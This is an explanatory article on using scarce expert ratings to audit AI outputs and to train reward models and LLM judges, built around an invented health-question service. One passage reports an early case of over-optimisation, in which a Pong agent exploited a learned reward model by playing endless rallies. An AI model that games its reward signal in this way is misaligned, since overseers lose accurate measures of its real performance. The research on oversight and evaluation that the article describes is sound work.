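# Using a small number of expert ratings to measure average performance and to train models that predict ratings

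## Expert ratings and the two jobs they do

An AI system can answer questions or write reports much faster than experts can check them. The people who run such systems therefore tend to pay experts to rate a small share of the outputs. They use these ratings to measure the system's average performance and to train a second model to predict how the experts would have rated the rest.

An invented service, used here as an example, answers 200,000 health questions a month. Each answer is an *output* of the system. The service can pay clinicians to read 600 answers a month, which is its *rating budget*. A clinician scores each of these answers from 1 to 5 in reply to a fixed question, and each score is an *expert rating*. A score of 4 or 5 counts as acceptable, and 80% of all the service's answers would get one. The scores have a standard deviation of 1, so a typical score is about a point from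 the average.

The managers want one number for the month from the 600 ratings, perhaps the average rating or the share of acceptable answers. They also want a predicted rating for each of the 199,400 answers that no clinician read, because a list of the answers that are probably bad would show them what to fix.

A budget of 600 covers 0.3% of the answers, a larger share than experts review at the largest services. According to OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), more than 230 million people a week bring health questions to ChatGPT, in billions of messages, while physicians have reviewed just over 700,000 example responses since the work began. Hiring more physicians would not close that gap. Even for the invented service, reading every answer at five minutes each would take about 16,700 hours a month, the full-time work of roughly a hundred clinicians. Some judgements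 also take far longer than five minutes. *Metric Match* (2026), a paper on checking automated raters, cites oncologists who cost up to $500 an hour for tasks that can take several hours.

### One number for the month

The 200,000 answers are the *population*, and the 600 that clinicians read are the *sample*. If the service picks the 600 at random after the month's answers have gone out, the sample's average will be close to the population's, and the managers can calculate how close it is likely to be. The *standard error* is the typical distance between the two averages if the sampling were repeated many times. It equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of ratings, here 1/√600, or about 0.04 points. Roughly 95% of random samples have an average within two standard errors of the population's, so a measured average of 4.1 has a margin of about 0.08 either way.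 Halving that margin would take four times as many ratings. An estimate like this, given with its margin, is called an *audit*.

The estimate's *variance* measures how much it would vary from one random sample to the next (the standard error is its square root). *Bias* is an error in one direction that remains however many ratings the service buys. If clinicians read only the answers that users complained about, the average will be too low, and collecting 6,000 such ratings would make the estimate more precise but still too low.

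An error in rating a single output barely changes the average. If a clinician misreads an answer and gives it a 2 when it deserved a 4, the average of 600 ratings falls by about 0.003. Errors in opposite directions largely cancel, but errors in the same direction add up.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes a small audit at Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi. Penda had built a tool on a large language model (LLM) that comments on clinicians' notes and flags possible errors. Its quality team drew 100 cases at random and scored the tool's comments from 1 to 5. The team gave 64 fives, 21 fours and 14 threes, and set one case aside for lack of documentation. The average score of 4.5 persuaded the team to develop the tool further, but it could not show which of the tool's unscored comments were poor.

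### A rating for every answer

The service needs a *predictor* to find the poor answers, which is a model that estimates the rating an expert would give an answer. The rated answers used to fit the predictor are its *training data*. A flexible model can fit those ratings almost perfectly by memorizing them, including their quirks, and still predict poorly on other answers. So the service might train on 500 of its rated answers and keep the other 100 as *test data*, to see how well the predictor does on answers it wasn't trained on.

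Predictors go by several names. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward, the predictor is called a *reward model* because its predictions stand in for the reward. If it gives one draft answer 4.6 and another 2.1, training pushes the system towards drafts like the first. An *LLM judge* is a language model that scores outputs, often using only a prompt that contains the clinicians' rating form. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) puts the cost of a human judgement at about $5 and an LLM judge's at a cent or less, so scoring the whole month would cost about $1 million with people and at most $2,000 with the judge. But LLM judges make systematic errors, including sensitivity to the wording of the prompt and positional bias (*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, 2026). A judge with positional bias may pick answer A over answer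 B, then pick B when someone swaps the order.

*Correlation* measures how closely predicted and actual ratings rise and fall together, from −1 through 0 (no linear relation) to 1. A correlation of 0.8 is useful because the typical error falls from 1 point to 0.6 after the best straight-line adjustment. But correlation is unaffected by a constant error. A predictor that rates every answer exactly half a point too high has a perfect correlation of 1 with the experts and ranks the answers correctly, yet its average is off by about twelve of the audit's standard errors. Conversely, a predictor that gives 4.1 to every answer in a month whose true average is 4.1 gets the average exactly right, but its ratings don't distinguish a dangerous answer from an excellent one.

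Penda provides an example close to the case of a judge that sorts visits well but estimates their average badly. After the audit, Penda gave a later version of the tool to about half its clinicians, and Korom and colleagues compared the two groups over 39,849 patient visits. A panel of 108 physicians rated a random 5,666 of the visits, and two OpenAI models given the same instructions rated all of them. On the scale for history-taking (the questions and examination that open a visit), the rating from one of the models, GPT-4.1, was within a point of the physician's 87.0% of the time, while two physicians' ratings were within a point of each other 77.8% of the time. By that standard, the LLM judge looks like an excellent substitute for a physician rater.

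The averages still differed. The physicians' ratings implied that the tool cut history-taking errors by 31.8% (95% interval 21.9% to 40.5%), while GPT-4.1's ratings implied a cut of 46.5% (42.5% to 50.2%). GPT-4.1's interval is much narrower because it rated far more visits, and the two intervals don't overlap. The estimates also differed widely for treatment errors, at 12.7% from the physicians and 21.5% from GPT-4.1, but they nearly matched for errors in ordering tests, at 10.3% and 9.9%. Nobody could have known where they would match without the physicians' ratings. These comparisons don't prove the physicians right about the care itself, since random disagreement over what counts as an error tends to shrink a measured difference. But as estimates of what physicians would say on average, GPT-4.1's more precise figures were wrong for at least two types of error.

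Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, objects to a common practice that this result makes look risky. Teams collect some expert ratings, show that an LLM judge agrees with them well enough, and then report only the judge's scores. Agreement on individual outputs does not justify this.

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a test of AI models on professional work such as spreadsheets and legal documents, uses expert ratings separately to measure average performance and to train a model that predicts ratings. Experts compared unlabeled work by AI models and a human professional on 220 tasks. They made 1,980 comparisons for each model, which took over an hour each on average. The main reported averages come from these comparisons. The experts judged 47.6% of the work by Claude Opus 4.1, the best performer of that round, to be as good as the human's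 or better. The team also trained a grader to predict the experts' verdicts. It agreed with the experts 66% of the time, while experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. The team released the grader as a cheap proxy but still recommended human experts for grading.

### Which answers to rate

The two jobs also differ earlier, when the service decides which 600 answers the clinicians should read. To measure the average, it needs a sample that resembles the month, which mostly means ordinary answers to ordinary questions. That sample can be less useful for training the predictor, because after a few hundred competent answers about cold remedies, another one improves the model very little, while a borderline answer about chest pain may improve it a lot.

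*Active learning* is the deliberate choice of informative training examples. Kim distinguishes it from evaluation by purpose, since active learning uses human labels to improve a model's later predictions, whereas an evaluation is done to learn the labels themselves.

Mixing up the two purposes mostly harms measurement. Suppose the service sends clinicians the 600 answers its predictor is least sure of, and they find 55% acceptable, when the true figure for the month is 80%. In *Active Testing*, Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021) point out that the cases a model is least certain about tend to be harder than average, so a plain average over them will probably overstate the error rate. They judge this bias far more harmful for testing than for training. They also acknowledge that, although random sampling is unbiased, a small random sample can give an estimate far from the true figure in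 any given month.

Training can suffer less than measurement from a lopsided selection of examples. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, found that the effect on training depends on the model. In a simple model such as linear regression, every example affects the whole fitted line, so a lopsided selection distorts it everywhere, and correcting for the selection helps. In a large neural network, an example mostly affects predictions for similar inputs. The correction can then be useless or harmful, because the lopsided selection sometimes helps the network do well on new cases. They distinguish this effect from the inflated score a model gets on its own training data, which reweighting the sample does not remove.

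### Where the idea comes from

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, described a version of this problem in 2016 and called it *semi-supervised reinforcement learning*. A learning system ordinarily observes its reward after every episode, meaning each complete attempt at a task. In Christiano's setting, it observes the reward on only a small fraction of episodes, but its performance on all of them still counts. These episodes may be chosen at random, or the learner may request the reward on those expected to be most informative. A learner that ignored the other episodes would improve very slowly. Christiano hoped it could instead learn easily observed signs of the reward and use them when the reward itself was unavailable.

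A year later Christiano and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, made this work with people in the loop. Their agents controlled simulated robots or played Atari games and never saw the true score. Contractors with a one- or two-sentence description of the task watched pairs of clips, each a second or two long, and said which they preferred. A separate reward model learned to predict those choices. It assigned a reward to each moment, added the rewards up over a clip to get a total R, and turned two totals into a probability:

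P(A preferred to B) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)))

Equal totals give 50%, and a lead of one point gives 73%. The agent then trained to maximize the predicted reward while new comparisons kept arriving.

People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agents' behaviour. With 700 comparisons, the simulated robots performed nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. The Atari agents needed 5,500 comparisons, and their results were less consistent. One robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took under an hour.

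Two side experiments by Christiano and colleagues matter for anyone who can collect only a few ratings. They normally sent people the pairs on which several copies of the reward model disagreed most, but on some tasks this did worse than choosing pairs at random. When they instead collected all the comparisons at the start, the agent went on to behave in ways the reward model had not been trained on. In the game Pong, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and played endless identical rallies. This is an early case of over-optimisation, where training keeps raising the predicted rating after the real rating has stopped rising.

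Those labels were cheap, however, because each took a contractor only three to five seconds. Shlegeris (2024), in *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, considered expensive labels. Shlegeris thought the more central case in supervising very capable AI was a system that takes a great many actions, any one of which a person could assess with enough time, although discussions often focus on actions that no human could understand. A developer then has to choose how much human effort to spend on each action, which determines how subtle a flaw the reviewers can catch. If more capable models also learn more from each example, the best plan may be to buy far fewer labels and spend far more on each.

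Mallen and Belrose (2024) tested this trade-off in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*. They priced a correct label at $1 and an unreliable one, from a small language model, at 10 cents, and trained a larger model on different mixtures. Buying only unreliable labels worked best with budgets up to about $64, buying only correct labels worked best from $1,024, and a mixture worked best in between. Larger models needed fewer examples, and GPT-4o-mini reached 92% accuracy on a multiple-choice exam with about ten. The result gives some support to Shlegeris's view, but Mallen and Belrose call the evidence on model size weak, and the tasks were standard language benchmarks, for which models' initial training prepares them unusually well.

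This result applies to predictors, though. Hurried ratings help with the monthly average only if their errors cancel out. If hurried clinicians tend to miss the same dangerous omissions, 3,000 quick ratings may give the managers a less accurate average than 600 careful ones.

### Too little time, or nobody able to judge

Shlegeris's argument rests on a distinction between outputs that are too expensive for experts to judge and outputs that experts could never judge reliably. Shlegeris concedes that the distinction fades when a single assessment would cost more than the whole AI project, but otherwise it matters a good deal. Sampling and prediction get more use out of the ratings that experts have time to give, but both assume that those ratings are informative. If nobody can tell a good output from a bad one, a larger sample only measures the raters' mistaken opinion more precisely, and a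 predictor learns to reproduce it.

Time can also run short in two ways, and Shlegeris distinguishes having too few labels from getting them too late. The health service can still use a rating that arrives after three weeks in its monthly average, but can't use it to stop a bad answer before the patient reads it.

Experts can mostly judge health answers but lack the time to do so. At Penda, each of 1,387 visits was rated by two physicians, who had video training and worked examples for every score. Their agreement on whether a visit contained an error ranged from 0.22 to 0.29, depending on the type of error, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Some of the disagreement may come from the wording of the question or from thin notes, which a better rating task could improve, and some may be real disagreement about medicine.

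## Designing the rating task and choosing the raters

### The question

When asked "Is this a good answer?", each clinician has to decide what "good" means. One might grade only medical accuracy, while another might mark down correct advice that a frightened patient couldn't follow. The health service could instead ask whether a patient could safely act on the answer without speaking to anyone. That question is narrower, but it measures only safety, and a safe answer can be useless. If the managers care about both safety and usefulness, they need two questions, which take more of the clinicians' time.

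A narrow question doesn't always produce much more agreement. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) reanalysed scores from an OpenAI project in which 15 trained raters scored summaries of news articles from 1 to 7 on four questions. The question about factual accuracy had a firm rule that any statement in the summary that wasn't in the article, however small, capped the score at 5. The question about overall quality let raters count anything else they thought important. Two raters of the same summary gave identical accuracy scores 68.5% of the time, and identical overall scores much less often. But so many summaries got a 7 for accuracy that two raters would often match by chance. On a measure that corrects for chance and gives partial credit for near misses, agreement was 0.50 for accuracy and 0.47 for overall quality.

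Clinicians may also disagree because they know too little about the patient. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, studied 60,896 yes-or-no judgements by 186 physicians on whether an AI's health answer met a written criterion. The physicians split on 22.5% of the cases. When the conversation lacked context or had ambiguous wording, the odds of a split were 2.55 times as high as when nothing was uncertain. When the medicine itself was uncertain, the odds didn't rise. Physicians therefore seem to disagree more when they have to guess the patient's situation. The service can reduce the guessing by showing clinicians the whole conversation and stating what they should assume about the patient. The improvement would probably be small, because missing information explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

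### Scores, comparisons and the scale

A clinician could read two answers and pick the better one instead of scoring a single answer. A harsh clinician marks both answers down, so the harshness doesn't affect which one they pick. Comparisons also stay useful as a system improves, whereas scores tend to bunch at the top of the scale. When OpenAI had raters score summaries for accuracy and coherence, most gave mainly sevens, the top score. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish could not tell whether the summaries were that good or the raters were failing to distinguish them.

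However, comparisons don't show how good the answers are in absolute terms. If clinicians prefer this month's answers to last month's 60% of the time, both months' answers may still be full of dangerous advice. GDPval addressed this by comparing AI work with a human professional's, but that requires paying the professional. The health service needs absolute scores for its monthly audit, but a predictor that only has to rank draft answers can learn from comparisons, as the one trained on pairs of robot clips did.

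The service must also choose how many points the scale has. Managers can easily understand a yes-or-no verdict on whether an answer is acceptable, and 600 independent verdicts would give an 80% share a standard error of 1.6 percentage points. But a slightly unclear answer and a lethal one would both count as the same failure. An average of scores from 1 to 5 can also mislead. The average is 4.0 whether every answer in a month gets a 4 or three quarters get a 5 and the rest get a 1. The clinicians can score from 1 to 5, and the managers can report both the average and the share acceptable without collecting more ratings.

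Merging the points of a rating scale into fewer categories can lower agreement between raters. In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied a forecasting tournament whose participants rated one another's written explanations from 1 to 5. Chance-corrected agreement between pairs of raters averaged 0.24 on the original scale, 0.20 when the researchers merged the scores into three categories, and 0.12 when they merged them into two. Because the scores were merged afterwards, raters who had only two options from the start might have agreed more.

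### Rubrics and written reasons

A *rubric* is a written description of what each score means. OpenAI's rubric for coherence defined a 1 as impossible to understand, a 4 as a bit hard to understand because of mistakes or confusing phrasing, and a 7 as perfectly clear. Raters used their own judgment for the scores in between. The health service might define a 3 as correct but missing something the patient needed, and a 2 as likely to make some patients put off care. These definitions make it easier to add a clinician halfway through the year without changing what a 3 means.

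The evidence on how much rubrics help is mixed. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), a study of AI answers to users with symptoms of psychosis, psychologists and psychiatrists helped write the criteria, and non-specialist raters reached substantial agreement. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI Safety Testing*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) gave three certified psychiatrists a calibrated rubric and 360 AI answers to invented messages about mental health. The psychiatrists rated each answer on eight factors. The *reliability* of their ratings, the share of the variation that reflects differences between answers rather than between raters or occasions, ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, below a common minimum of 0.40.

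The tasks differed, so these results don't show that laypeople rate better than psychiatrists. A plausible explanation is that raters without clinical training rely almost entirely on the rubric, while psychiatrists also use what they have learned from their own patients. If so, high agreement may only show that everyone followed the same simple rule. Rewording the criteria may not reduce disagreement much. Borgohain and Mariathas found more disagreement over criteria that called for a value judgement than over factual ones, but the wording and length features they tested explained only about 1% of the disagreement.

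The service can also ask clinicians to explain their scores. If an explanation adds two minutes to a five-minute rating, the same money buys about 430 ratings instead of 600. But the service can then see whether a low score came from a dangerous dose or from a misreading, and developers can use the explanations as a training signal. The explanations won't be a complete record of how clinicians decided. Karvetski and colleagues point out that forecasters leave out reasoning they find hard to put into words and sometimes write a justification after the fact.

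Asking clinicians for reasons on a random fifth of the 600 answers, after they have entered the score, takes less time than asking about every answer and doesn't tempt them to give higher scores. Asking only about scores of 3 or below would also cover about 120 answers, but a clinician in a hurry may then give a 4 to avoid typing.

### Whether ratings track quality

Raters can agree and still give high ratings for the wrong qualities. This is hard to check for health answers, because the service providing them seldom learns what happened to the patient. Ratings of forecasts are easier to check, because they can be compared with whether the predicted event occurred.

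The tournament that Karvetski and colleagues analysed ran from 2011 to 2015 with funding from a US intelligence research agency. In the last season, the organizers showed selected explanations of forecasts to other forecasters, who had already made forecasts on the same questions. These raters saw each explanation but not its probability. They scored its usefulness from 1 to 5, using a rubric based on the tournament's own checklist for sound forecasting. The researchers kept 5,190 explanations with at least three ratings each, for a total of 58,104 ratings.

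The average rating had a correlation of 0.62 with the square root of the explanation's word count (the square root reduces the influence of very long texts), but only 0.07 with the forecast's accuracy, measured against other recent forecasts on the same question. So the raters gave a lot of credit for length, even though it had almost no relation to accuracy (a correlation of −0.03).

The problem is somewhat smaller than the 0.07 suggests. A single event is a noisy test, because a careful forecaster who says 80% will look wrong one time in five. Even the best text-based measure in the study reached only 0.23. For that measure, an LLM scored each explanation on sixty reasoning patterns, and the researchers chose the weights that best predicted accuracy in earlier seasons, an advantage the human raters didn't have. Under their rubric, the raters also judged use of the checklist, and they may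 have done that well.

Averaging the ratings made them much more informative. Among 141 forecasters with at least ten rated explanations each, a forecaster's average rating had a correlation of 0.40 with their overall accuracy, even though the ratings were a very poor guide to any single forecast. By analogy, a set of ratings might support a comparison of two systems even if each rating is a poor guide to one output.

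Karvetski and colleagues then looked at a newer forecasting experiment in which participants rated how helpful an explanation was for updating their own forecasts. Across 42,809 explanations, the ratings had a correlation of 0.19 with accuracy and still had a correlation of 0.53 with the square root of length. The different question may have helped, but the forecasters, the topics and the measure of accuracy also changed.

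It isn't clear how far this carries over to clinicians. The raters were fellow forecasters, often experienced, judging claims about the future that nobody could check yet. A clinician can recognize a wrong dose however long the answer is. But a long answer gives a clinician more correct statements to reward, and someone with five minutes per answer may take thoroughness as a sign of quality. A correlation between ratings and length wouldn't be enough to show bias, because a longer answer may include a warning that the patient needs. The service could test for bias by padding some answers with harmless repetition and giving the original and padded versions to different clinicians. It could also plant known errors and count how many the clinicians catch.

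### Experts and cheaper raters

A qualified expert isn't necessarily the right person to rate a given answer. Matching raters to answers by specialty, such as asking a cardiologist to rate answers about the heart, may not make the ratings more dependable. Borgohain and Mariathas found no sign that physicians disagreed less within their own specialty, but they had to infer each physician's specialty from the cases that physician had rated, so they could have missed a real effect.

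Laypeople cost less, so the service could afford many more of their ratings. Like hurried clinicians, though, they may all tend to miss the same dangers. Adding more lay raters won't fix that, but a small set of expert ratings can correct for it. Suppose lay raters approve 95% of the answers that clinicians would accept and 40% of those that clinicians would reject. In a month when 80% of answers are acceptable, they will approve 84%. If clinicians rate a random sample of the same answers, the service can estimate the 95% and the 40%, then calculate the share of acceptable answers as (84 − 40) / (95 − 40) = 80%. The 40% is the less certain estimate because it is based only on the answers that clinicians reject, about one in five of those they rate.

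*Efficient Model Performance Evaluation Using a Combination of Expert and Crowd-sourced Labels* (Corbett-Davies, Nguyen and Weinsberg, 2026) presents a fuller method called Maven, which combines scarce expert labels with plentiful crowd labels to estimate how well a model performs on yes-or-no tasks. Maven is a hierarchical Bayesian model, meaning that it estimates several related unknowns together and carries the uncertainty about each into the final estimate. It uses how the evaluated model's scores rank the items, so it still works when different models spread their scores differently. On simulated and real data, its estimates had less bias than those from crowd labels alone and less variance than those from expert labels alone. Meta uses Maven to measure models in production.

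The simple correction above assumes that lay raters are equally unreliable on every item. *Crowdsourcing with Contextual Uncertainty*, an earlier paper from Meta by Nguyen, Shi and colleagues, instead lets labelers' accuracy vary with a classifier's score for the item. Lay raters might, for example, judge obviously good health answers well but be close to guessing on borderline ones. Both methods need crowd labels that carry some information about what an expert would decide. For answers about rare drug interactions, the labels may carry almost none, and the service would then need to pay clinicians to rate them.

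### Severe raters and cautious raters

Some clinicians give lower scores than their colleagues would give to the same answers. This tendency, called *rater severity*, lowers the average. Other clinicians rarely use a 1 or a 5, which specialists in educational testing call *centrality*. This makes good and bad answers look more alike than they are.

The *many-facet Rasch model*, which comes from educational testing, estimates both habits together with the quality of each output. It treats the scale as a series of steps. For a single question, the model describes the odds that an answer gets a score of k and not the score just below it:

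log(P(k) / P(k − 1)) = quality − severity − step(k)

Here quality describes the answer, severity describes the clinician, and step(k) is the difficulty of getting from a rating of k − 1 to a rating of k. Suppose an answer has a quality of 1.5 and the step from 4 to 5 has a difficulty of 1. For a clinician of average severity, 0, the right-hand side is 0.5, so the odds of a 5 rather than a 4 are about 1.65 to 1. For a clinician with a severity of 1, the right-hand side is −0.5 and the odds fall to about 0.61 to 1, which makes a 4 more likely than a 5 for the same answer.

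Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish used a version with an extra term for the difficulty of each question, because it may be harder for a summary to score well on coverage than on coherence. They also gave each rater a separate set of steps. A rater who avoids the ends of the scale has widely spaced steps, because the top step is unusually hard to pass and the bottom step unusually easy. The spread of a rater's steps therefore measures this tendency, called centrality.

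The model requires some answers to be rated by more than one clinician. If only one clinician rates all the answers about heart disease, a low average could mean that the clinician is harsh or that the answers are bad. Having other clinicians rate a few of the same answers makes it possible to tell which. Assigning answers at random also helps, because each clinician's batch should then be about equally good.

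Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish applied the adjustment to 6,312 ratings of OpenAI's summaries, and it changed the ranking of the 19 sources, which included several AI systems and human writers. On raw averages, T5, a system that had learned from example summaries, ranked first among the AI systems. After the adjustment, two systems trained on human feedback ranked above both T5 and the human writers. One of the 15 raters was unusually harsh and rarely used the ends of the scale, and that rater's scores had lowered the raw average of one of these two systems.

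There are two reasons to doubt the size of this change. First, the researchers couldn't get a joint model to work, so they fitted the model to each source separately, and the resulting scales may not share a zero point. Second, they report that most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they took on. A harsh rater would lower all 19 scores, so severity alone should barely affect the ranking. The researchers call the analysis a proof of concept, which seems right. The method looks more useful for identifying a clinician who needs retraining than for revising a ranking.

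No adjustment of this kind can correct for harshness that the whole panel shares. The Rasch model measures each rater's harshness only relative to the other raters, so it can show that one clinician is harsher than another, but not that all six clinicians on a panel are harsher than the rest of the profession.

### More clinicians or more answers

The service's ratings have a variance of 1. Suppose 0.6 of it comes from real differences between answers, 0.1 from differences in severity between clinicians, and 0.3 from residual noise, such as tiredness or one clinician's dislike of one particular phrase. If the clinicians are a random draw from the profession and share the ratings equally, the variance of the monthly average is:

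0.6 / (number of answers) + 0.1 / (number of clinicians) + 0.3 / (number of ratings)

The table gives the standard error, which is the square root of this sum, for three ways of allocating 600 ratings. It also gives the *effective sample size*, the number of fully independent ratings that would produce the same standard error.

| Answers | Ratings per answer | Clinicians | Standard error | Effective sample size |
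|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 1 | 6 | 0.135 | 55 |
| 600 | 1 | 60 | 0.056 | 316 |
| 200 | 3 | 6 | 0.142 | 50 |

The usual formula for the standard error, 1/√600, gives 0.04, which would be correct if 600 different clinicians each rated one answer. With six clinicians, the true standard error is more than three times as large, and collecting more ratings from them barely reduces it. Even 6,000 answers would only lower it to 0.130, because the ratings would still reflect the habits of the same six people. Spreading the original 600 answers over 60 clinicians lowers it to 0.056. When the average is meant to represent the profession, adding raters can therefore reduce the error more than adding answers.

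The managers may not need that average. If they only want to know what their own six clinicians think, the severity term disappears and the standard error is 0.039. If they want to compare this month with last month, the same six clinicians are a good choice, because their severity affects both months and mostly cancels if it doesn't drift. A panel of 60 also has drawbacks that aren't in the formula. The service would have to train ten times as many people, and each would rate only ten answers, too few to show whether any of them is harsh.

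The 0.1 for severity is invented, and real values vary a lot. In the HealthBench data, Borgohain and Mariathas attributed only 2.4% of the variance to differences between physicians. Even that share would give the service a standard error of about 0.075 with six clinicians, nearly double the textbook figure. Among the three psychiatrists that Jafari and colleagues studied, gaps between raters reached 1.69 points on a 5-point scale. The service would have to measure how much its own clinicians differ in severity, for example by having them all rate the same few dozen answers.

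Borgohain and Mariathas attributed another 15.8% of the variance to the criterion and treated the remaining 81.8% as case-specific noise. That probably overstates the noise, because their model has no term for the quality of the individual answer, so real differences between answers are counted as noise too. Their other figures allow a rough estimate of reliability. Physicians said yes 77% of the time, so two judgements of unrelated cases would differ about 35% of the time, while two physicians judging the same case differed about 22% of the time. That implies a reliability of roughly 0.4, which is poor, but much better than it would be if 81.8% of the variance were noise.

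### Several ratings for one answer

In the example, rating 200 answers three times each made the monthly average slightly less precise, but it would make the result for each answer much more reliable. Averaging ratings from three different clinicians raises reliability from 0.6 to about 0.82. Repeat ratings make sense when a decision depends on one answer, or when the service wants cleaner data for testing its predictor, because noisy ratings limit how accurate any predictor can appear.

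In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) at Google and the Rochester Institute of Technology studied this trade-off in a different setting. They examined how to divide a fixed number of ratings between items and raters per item when the aim is to tell which of two AI models behaves more like human raters. They built a simulator and fitted it to real ratings of toxic comments, chatbot safety, offensive text and tweets about jobs. Simulated model A gave answers in the same proportions as people, while model B did the same with some noise added, so A was better by construction. They varied the total from 100 to 50,000 ratings and the number of raters per item from 1 to 500, and checked which combinations let them reliably distinguish A from B.

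The best division depended on the measure. Accuracy, here the share of items on which a model's most common response matched the most common human response, worked best with one or two raters per item for four of the five sets of ratings. *Total variation* compares the full spread of responses, so it treats a 60–40 split among raters as different from a 90–10 split. It worked best with 40 to 240 raters per item.

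As an item gets more ratings, its most common response becomes more predictable for the noisy model B as well as the better model A, so B catches up on accuracy. When the total number of ratings is fixed, more ratings per item also means fewer items, which makes the comparison more erratic. In one simulation with 2,500 ratings, A beat B on accuracy 86% of the time with one rating per item, but only 41% of the time with 100 ratings on each of 25 items. Total variation uses the minority responses too, so the extra ratings could still inform the comparison. A beat B on that measure 86% of the time with one rating per item and 87% with 250.

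Korn and Welty (2026) stress in *Building better AI benchmarks*, a later summary for general readers, that about 1,000 ratings can be enough if the split between the number of items and the number of raters per item suits the measure. They add that the customary one to five raters per item is often too few, and that capturing the range of human opinion often takes more than ten. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024), an earlier study using a related simulator, found that up to 100 responses per item could give more reproducible results for the same total number of responses.

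The health service's monthly average is closer to the case where rating more answers works better than collecting more ratings per answer, so the service shouldn't read this as advice to have ten clinicians rate 60 answers. It would need many raters per answer if it wanted to know, say, what proportion of clinicians would call a particular answer unsafe. The 1,000 figure also comes from simulations of one fairly large difference between models, and Pandita and colleagues had not tested it on newly collected ratings.

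Their simulator also assumed that ratings of different items are independent, but the same people usually rate many items. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) dropped that assumption in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* by resampling either whole raters, with all their ratings, or whole batches of items, with their raters. For toxic comments, which the same people had rated in batches of 20, the number of ratings needed to distinguish the models by accuracy rose from 500 to 2,500. As with the six clinicians, an analysis that ignores who gave the ratings will make the result look more certain than it is.

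### When experts hold different views

So far, we have treated disagreement between raters as error that averages out. That is right for careless mistakes, such as misreading a sentence, but less clearly right for the three psychiatrists. They disagreed most about answers on suicide and self-harm, where mistakes matter most, and least about answers on attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. On one of the eight factors, they agreed less than would be expected by chance. When Jafari and colleagues interviewed them, each described a consistent way of judging. One put safety first, one cared most about keeping the person engaged, and one paid particular attention to culture.

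Suppose an answer tells a user in distress to call a crisis line and says little else. The first psychiatrist might give it a 5 and the second a 2. The average, 3.5, is a middling score that reflects neither psychiatrist's opinion. Jafari and colleagues argue that developers should preserve such disagreements and learn from them instead of averaging the scores. Their evidence is limited because three people are too few to show how common each view is, and people can describe a habit as a philosophy when interviewed. The service also has to send the user a single answer, even when the psychiatrists disagree.

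The HealthBench results make it harder to attribute most disagreement to differences in principle. Physicians were no more likely to disagree on medically uncertain questions than on questions without uncertainty. They tended to agree on clearly good or clearly bad answers and disagree on borderline ones. Removing the votes of seven outlying physicians lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points, so harsh individuals weren't the main cause either.

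The service can measure the monthly average without resolving real differences of opinion among clinicians, as long as it recruits enough of them to represent those differences. It would then have a fair estimate of average professional opinion, which may not match any one clinician's standard. For individual answers, the managers may have to choose between the clinicians' views. They could write into the rubric that answers about self-harm must put safety first, but the ratings would then measure compliance with the managers' policy more than the clinicians' own judgement.

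The service could find out why two clinicians disagree by showing them each other's written reasons and asking both to score the answer again. Their scores should converge if one of them had missed a sentence, but will probably stay apart if they want different things from the answer. The service should also keep the original scores, because some clinicians will defer to a more senior colleague.

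## Drawing the sample and measuring average performance

Once the clinicians have a question, a scale and a rubric, the health service has to decide which 600 answers they will read, and what their scores reveal about the other 199,400. A sound audit goes through these steps:

1. Define the population and the period, for example every answer that went out to a user in March, including refusals and follow-up replies.
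2. Log every answer, with as much of the conversation as a clinician would need to judge it.
3. Draw 600 answers from the log at random. Each answer then has the same *inclusion probability*, meaning the same chance of selection, here 0.3%.
4. Hide the draw from the system, so that nothing in a request or its timing reveals which answers clinicians will read.
5. Have the clinicians rate the answers.
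6. Calculate the average rating and the share acceptable.
7. Report both with their margins of error, along with how many answers the service drew and how many the clinicians rated.

Mistakes in the first two steps can't be fixed later. If the log loses answers whenever the server is overloaded, the sample can't include them. The service must also decide what it is counting. If it draws 600 users and one answer from each, a person who asked one question counts as much as a person who asked fifty. This choice can change the result a lot. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports signs of suicidal planning or intent in the conversations of about 0.15% of weekly users, and signs of suicidal thoughts in about 0.05% of messages.

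The managers may also want to know about performance in other months. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy across all the similar questions that someone might ask. March's log is a fixed set, so a random sample from it supports a conclusion about April only if the questions and the system stay much the same.

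The margin of error covers only the uncertainty from having this panel of clinicians rate a random sample of answers instead of all 200,000. A harsher panel would have given a different average, and the three psychiatrists whom Jafari and colleagues studied disagreed so much that replacing one of them could have changed the result.

### Choosing after the system has acted

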